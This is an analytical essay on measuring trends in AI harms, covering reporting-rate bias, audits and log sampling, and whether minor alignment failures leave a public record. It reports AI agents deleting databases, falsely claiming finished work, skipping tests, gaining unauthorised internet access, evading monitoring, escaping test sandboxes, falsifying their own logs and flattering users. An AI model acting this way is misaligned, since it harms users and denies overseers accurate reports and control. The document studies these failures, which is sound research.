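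The matching AIID entries for 2024 described an estimated two instances of harm. Those for 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025, at least 5,000 times as many. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

A harm that has become too common for individual coverage can reappear in the database when a news story reports a statistic about it. Counting entries treats that story as one more case, while counting the people it describes makes the harm appear to jump in the month the statistic came out. Analysts should exclude such stories from both counts and look up the data behind them. A growing share of these stories would suggest that journalists have stopped covering individual cases.

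### When a stable bias stops being stable

Stable biases cancel out of a trend, as Mengesha and colleagues argue, but a changing reporting rate distorts it. They require the analyst to use a fixed measurement protocol, which controls only the analyst's part of the process. An analyst can search the AIID with the same software and question every year while fewer victims speak up and fewer journalists write about them.

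Their self-harm estimate can be used to test how much this matters. They simulated many combinations of errors, allowing for up to a factor of two in each year's harm and 1.5 in each year's exposure. Of the total weight, 58.6% went to "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, and 9.8% went to "escalating", in which both rise. The other 31.6% was unclassifiable.

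The simulated errors are as likely to push the trend up as down, whereas a familiarity effect pushes it only down. If the harm figures had come from news reports and the reporting rate had halved between the two years, the corrected growth in harm would be 3.3-fold, slightly faster than the growth in exposure. Repeating the calculation with this correction puts about 86% of the weight on "unclassifiable". A 44% fall in the reporting rate would be enough to remove the estimated improvement.

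Small changes in the reporting rate distort a trend less when the number of reports changes a lot. A 10% drop in the reporting rate hardly matters if reports grow tenfold, but it can turn a real 5% increase in harm into a recorded decline.

### Fixed-effort audits and random samples of logs

Auditors can look for a harm themselves, with the same effort in every period, instead of relying on reports. They might ask a chatbot the same 1,000 questions each quarter, or read a random sample of its conversations.

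Asking each version of a system the same questions shows whether it has improved on them. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. But a test made up of hard cases is a poor measure of how common harm is in ordinary use. Developers may also train a model on similar questions, so its score can improve more than its everyday behaviour. Keeping some questions secret reduces this problem.

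A random sample of logs can measure how common a harm is, but the sample must be large if the harm is rare. If 0.15% of users have a relevant conversation, a sample of 10,000 users will contain about 15 of them, with a margin of error of about 8, which is barely enough to detect the rate falling by half. A sample of 100,000 will contain about 150, with a margin of error of about 24.

Reviewers can save work by having software screen all conversations, then reading samples of both the flagged and unflagged ones. Suppose software flags 3,000 of a million conversations as possibly harmful. Reviewers read 300 of these and find that half are harmful, which implies 1,500 harmful conversations among those flagged. They also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find one harmful case, which implies about 100 more. This second check can reveal whether the software is missing new kinds of harm, but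 it is imprecise, because one case in 10,000 is compatible with anything from about 3 to 560 among all the unflagged conversations.

Familiarity can still affect the reviewers. In the blue-dot experiment, people became less likely to call borderline dots blue as blue dots became more common, and reviewers who see many flattering or misleading answers may stop counting the milder ones. Auditors can check for this by mixing last year's conversations, without dates, into this year's sample. If reviewers call fewer of the old conversations harmful than they did last year, their standard has changed. Reviewers already disagree considerably. OpenAI's clinicians, for example, agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

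Logs also have limits. Theodoro points out that security measures can show that nobody has altered a log, but not that it is complete, and that AI agents have sometimes deleted records of their own actions. Some harms are also hard to recognise in a single conversation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that emotional dependency builds up in private, so measuring it would probably mean following the same users over time. Outside auditors also need the developer's permission and a way to protect users' privacy before they can read any conversations.

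### Bounds and break-even values

If no independent measure exists, an analyst can still work out which trends are possible. Let d be the later reporting rate divided by the earlier one. Then

growth in events = growth in reports ÷ d.

Suppose that reports doubled and that the reporting rate was somewhere between 1% and 5% in each year. Then d, the later rate divided by the earlier one, could be anything from 0.2 to 5, so the change in events could be anything from a 60% fall to a tenfold increase. If there is good reason to believe that the rate did not rise and at most halved, d is between 0.5 and 1, and events grew two- to fourfold. Evidence about how much the reporting rate changed is therefore more useful here than evidence about its level.

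The number of genuine cases in a database also sets a minimum for the true number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues exclude any simulated harm figure below this minimum from their model. The minimum makes no practical difference when the database has a dozen cases and the estimate is in the millions. Comparing minimums from two periods doesn't establish a trend either, because the true number could have fallen while the recorded number rose.

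An analyst can also give a break-even value, as in the calculation for the insurers' ratio. For example, if reports fell by 20%, a drop of more than 20% in the reporting rate would mean that the harm grew. Readers can then use evidence from similar harms to judge whether a drop that large is plausible.

The number of cases of a harm is sometimes too uncertain to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate if the highest number that experts consider plausible is more than 100 times the lowest.

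### A recommended order

1. Measure the harm directly and repeat the measurement in the same way. Surveys suit harms that people notice, such as scams, and random samples of logs suit those they may miss, such as false answers. Where a law requires companies to report every case, use that record and check whether the rules have changed.
2. If direct measurement is too expensive to repeat every year, do it every few years. Use reports to fill the gaps, and re-estimate the reporting rate each time.
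3. If neither is possible, estimate harm and exposure separately from data on use, and show how the result changes with each assumption.
4. Compare the result with a severe outcome, provided that an institution records nearly every case and the share of harms that are severe has not changed.
5. Use capture-recapture only if at least one list does not depend on the news.
6. Treat an adjustment for public attention as a sensitivity test, and publish the trend with and without it.
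7. Give a break-even value for every trend that relies on reports. If a plausible change in the reporting rate would reverse the trend, describe its direction as unknown.

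## Common, minor alignment failures: would they leave a public record?

Correcting a trend requires a record of some kind, or someone willing to measure the harm directly. Minor alignment failures may have neither. An alignment failure is a case in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. The worst cases make headlines, but regular users of AI have probably met milder ones:

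- Flattery: a user describes a weak business plan, and the chatbot calls it brilliant.
- False claims that work is finished: an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) reports that it has checked 200 invoices when it has opened 40.
- Gaming of tests: a programmer asks for code that passes a set of automatic checks, and the agent skips the checks instead of fixing the code.
- Small unrequested actions: a user asks for a change to one file, and the agent also rewrites three others.

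Common Dreams describes users whose agents pretended to have completed tasks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent planned in its written reasoning to cheat by skipping the tests.

Minor alignment failures might disappear from the public record as they become common, for four reasons. Public records mostly cover striking events. Minor failures often have no clear victim or date. The law requires reports only of much more serious events. Inside a company, staff who keep seeing the same anomaly come to treat it as a known limitation. If all four claims are right, these failures could become many times more common without any public sign of it.

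### Striking cases and dull ones

In April 2026, a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude took nine seconds to delete the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. This caused a 30-hour outage, according to AIM's entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). AIM also has an entry for a much smaller loss. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that deleted hundreds of emails against its owner's instructions. Most people who lose emails this way will not get an entry, and this story probably made the news because the owner, Summer Yue, is Meta's director of AI alignment.

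Specialists also favour the incidents they find interesting. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes only those that staff found most interesting in a quick review. Of the catalogue's 44 incidents, 26 came from companies or public documents, so at most 18 are from METR's own tests, and more than 80% of the cheating solutions were left out.

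The catalogue also depends on which companies publish. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's tests and behaviour at release, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Comparing companies by these numbers would mostly measure how open they are about incidents.

As with scams, a single entry can cover many failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a cybersecurity test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The AI Incident Database covers these nine runs in one entry, Incident 1633. The failure rate of 21% is more informative than the number of entries, although with so few runs the margin of error is wide,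 from about 11% to 35%.

### Failures without a victim or a date

Incident databases record discrete events, and a chatbot that agrees too readily every day for a year produces none. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a 14-year-old's relationship with a chatbot that lasted months and ended in the teenager's suicide, and notes that no single message in such a relationship needs to cross a safety threshold. This case has a date in the record because of the death.

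Flattery became news once, when it could be traced to a specific date. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was so flattering that users noticed at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. As Ezell and colleagues recount, even OpenAI was unsure of the cause, but it suggested that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have increased flattery when combined. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not routinely test models for flattery before release.

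AI models continued everyday flattery of users after the news coverage ended. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The study used test questions, so this figure doesn't measure how common flattery is in ordinary conversations.

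The difference in coverage resembles the pattern in the Twitter study of unusual weather, where people commented on departures from what they were used to. In April 2025, users could compare the chatbot with its behaviour a week earlier. If its flattery had grown to the same level over three years, there might have been no story.

A false claim of finished work can be tied to a date and a victim, but only if the user checks the work. Even then, an outsider may be unable to confirm what happened. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and activity logs. Without the logs, it is hard to tell a false claim from a misunderstanding, and the report may not meet a database's standard of evidence.

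### What companies disclosed in autumn 2026

In summer 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This led companies and outside researchers to search for other cases, and they found many.

Some incidents were small and left traces on other people's websites. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed tens of thousands of agent requests for a single news page. The wiki edits dated from May to July, but the wider public learned that agents had made them only after the larger break-in gave researchers a reason to look. This is a form of stimulated reporting, and it shows that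 a minor failure can go unrecognised even when the evidence is public.

Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). The figure, which came from unnamed sources, covered cases in which the companies' most advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing restrictions or trying to avoid monitoring. It included both failed and successful attempts, in tests and in real use. In some of the tests, staff were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave.

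Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Mills gives no number for those that did, and the investigations were ongoing, so nobody outside the companies can say how many people the incidents affected.

The total is also a poor measure of how often models misbehave. Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4% of 500,000 runs but only 0.4% of five million. The only rate in the article is for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks designed to be unsolvable any other way.

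Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder failures. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that a site had restricted, and got around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had disclosed earlier. They resemble the small unrequested actions that, according to the argument, will leave no record.

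The news did cover them, though mainly the strangest. The Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), published in Fortune, is about a model that sent Philadelphia police false information on an unsolved homicide while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. But Southern (2026) led with the bypassed site restrictions in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, published in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who work with websites. Dull failures can get coverage where readers have a practical interest in them.

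The false tip also shows how easily a failure can go unattributed. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected the failure in late September, and police learned of it in early October. Police criticised the delay. If Anthropic had not searched its records, police might have had no reason to connect the tip with AI.

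### What the law requires companies to report

The main legal reporting rules set thresholds far above everyday failures.

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models |
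| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, and near misses |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The deception category applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. Companies have 15 days to report under SB 53 and will have 72 hours under New York's law.

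Even the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting in California, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local. The office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An earlier draft was broader, but amendments listed in a California Assembly analysis narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

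OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require companies to routinely share what they learn with one another. After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

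All the mandatory rules apply to individual events, so small harms never add up to a reportable one. If a million users each lost 15 minutes to an AI's false claims that work was finished, they would lose 250,000 hours in total, or about 125 years of full-time work. No single case would come near a legal threshold.

The federal guidance, by contrast, does not require harm. Hoefer explains that an agent's action can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance would probably cover another of Anthropic's October cases, in which a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website because a practice form had failed to load. It would not cover flattery, and it would cover a false claim of finished work only if the claim significantly weakened human control.

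GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would bring many more small unrequested actions into official records. But tens of thousands of incidents are already under investigation, and individual reports could overwhelm a regulator, much as they overwhelmed the FDA before it accepted summaries of known device faults. Quarterly totals would be easier to handle, but companies would also need to give the number of runs.

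Stricter rules can also discourage people from looking for failures. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommends infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Hoefer argues that a frank report about what failed, and when staff knew, helps safety researchers but also anyone suing the company.

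### When an anomaly becomes a known limitation

The best-known account of how an organisation gets used to warning signs concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

Engineers knew about damage to the space shuttle's O-rings for years before the Challenger accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how they came to accept it. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, so the erosion they found after the second shuttle flight in 1981 was an anomaly. They studied it, concluded that the safety margin was large enough, and approved further flights. Later flights returned safely despite more damage. Each one made damage seem more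 normal, and the engineers gradually widened what they counted as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and on her account it did not require anyone to break a rule or hide anything.

Vaughan's case supports the claim that people can stop treating a repeated anomaly as a warning, but not that the anomaly disappears from the records. Engineers documented the damage and discussed it in formal reviews, though they changed how they labeled it.

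The label affected how people used the data. The night before the launch, engineers who were worried about the cold compared the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern. When the presidential commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four of the coldest launches but only three of the 20 warmer ones. The information existed, but counting only the problem flights hid the trend, just as a count of incidents does when nobody records exposure.

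Anthropic may offer a parallel. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It adds that the company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so staff had recorded them before the incidents.

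But a published description of a problem is weak evidence that a company has normalised it, because the company may have listed the problem while working on it. Vaughan could tell acceptance from ongoing work using interviews and thousands of internal documents, and nobody has done a comparable study of an AI company. The investigations so far have been much narrower. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but limited outside investigators to 18 days in June and July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked for the second time whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

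If staff file the first case of a behaviour as an incident but record the next thousand as a known limitation in a system card, the count of new incidents falls to zero even though the behaviour continues. The public can then track the behaviour only if the system card gives a rate and the next card measures it in the same way.

### Logs and tests can measure rates without the news

The main counterargument is that AI companies, unlike hospitals or police forces, automatically log much of what their products do. They can search these logs for a failure long after it happened, even if nobody reported it.

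A developer can find old failures by searching stored transcripts, as Anthropic did after the summer's incidents. Staff first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of unauthorised access. In August they discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. They then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this found no further cases as severe. The search covered mainly transcripts from testing and training, and was meant to find serious cases, not to count minor failures among customers.

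Companies publish some rates for minor failures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, lists results from automated monitoring. The model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. At those rates, a billion completions could include up to 100,000 cases of the first kind and 2,000 of the second.

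Such figures cannot show a trend, because they are only upper limits. If restriction-breaking rose ninefold, from 0.001% to 0.009%, the company could still publish "fewer than 0.01%". The rates also depend on how the company defines each failure. An agent's statement that it has finished a task, when it has finished only most of it, may not count as "clearly" dishonest. If a company changes its definition between models, the rates are no longer comparable, and outsiders cannot redo the count because the logs are private.

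In one test described in the same notes, researchers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview then behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. This is useful evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how often the model behaves destructively in ordinary coding sessions. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent".

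Some detection methods may get worse for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Researchers often catch an agent gaming a test by reading its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that strongly penalising reasoning that reveals such gaming during training can lead a model to hide the behaviour. The measured rate of cheating could then fall while the actual rate stayed the same.

Sampling real conversations avoids the artificiality of tests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude without people having to read them. It looked for interactions that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, including Claude emphatically confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted or were specially gifted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but were more common in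 conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The share of conversations that could cause such distortion grew over time.

News reports would probably miss a gradual trend like this. However, the trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so a change in who gives feedback, or in what they bother to rate, could also explain it. Familiarity could bias even a study based on logs if its sample depends on users' reactions. A random sample would remove that problem, but reviewers' standards could still drift.

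### Do users complain?

Another reply is that customers who pay for an AI system will complain if it fails them. This argument is most convincing for failures that cost money and are visible to the customer. A company whose agent deletes its database has good reason to complain, and a programmer will usually notice when code doesn't work.

Flattery is different, because people like it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, about 1,600 participants rated flattering responses as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgement. Even when customers do complain, the complaint may reach only the seller, as most complaints about consumer fraud do.

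Public posts are the best available record of complaints. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared on X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived users. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is an AIM entry on this study, so the 698 incidents could add as little as one to AIM's count.

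The study's last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as its first, but only 1.7 times as many posts discussing such behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that people quickly stop mentioning these failures. Growing interest in the subject would not easily explain the whole increase in incidents. But people were using agents more, and the study did not measure how much more, so the increase does not show that each use became riskier.

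The centre now runs an observatory that had recorded over 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. Most came from software developers using AI at work. The observatory says its figures are probably too low, because someone has to notice each incident, consider it significant and post about it. The figures may also be skewed towards developers, because they can check an agent's work more easily than someone who asks it to summarise a long report.

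Familiarity could strongly affect this count, because people post about things that surprise them. Suppose 5% of developers post about the first false claim of finished work they encounter, and 0.5% post about each later one. If 1,000 developers each encounter one, they write 50 posts. If each encounters ten, they write 95, so ten times as many failures produce less than twice as many posts. Researchers could test for this by asking a fixed panel of developers every few months how often an agent had falsely claimed to have finished work and whether they had posted about it.

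### Missing from the news, from databases or from every record

Failures that news outlets stop reporting may still be in a database, and those missing from both the news and databases may still be in a company's files. Minor alignment failures were never likely to get many individual stories, so familiarity can't reduce their coverage much. News outlets mainly report them as totals, as in the Axios story, or when a single case is unusual, as with the homicide tip.

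Public databases will miss most of them too. An entry for May to July 2026 in the AI Incident Database concerns advice from an internal Meta agent that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees without permission to see it. Bad advice that exposed nothing would normally be treated as a routine problem rather than an incident. A flat or falling number of entries is therefore almost no evidence about how common such failures are.

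Governments may hold information that the public cannot see. The California Assembly analysis notes that developers must give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. A regulator could therefore know that a failure was becoming more common while every public source suggested otherwise.

These failures are much less likely to vanish from all records, at least when people use a model on a company's own servers. In October, Anthropic could still reconstruct the visa applications from May and August. But a stored conversation becomes a record of flattery only if someone classifies it as flattery before the company deletes it. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. Logs can also be wrong. Mission Local reports that agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of their own activity logs.

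The claim that no record will exist is strongest for models people download and run themselves. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of these open-weight models have trouble observing incidents, and that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. If an agent on someone's computer falsely reports that a job is done, and the owner believes it or has stopped caring, the only trace may be a file on that computer.
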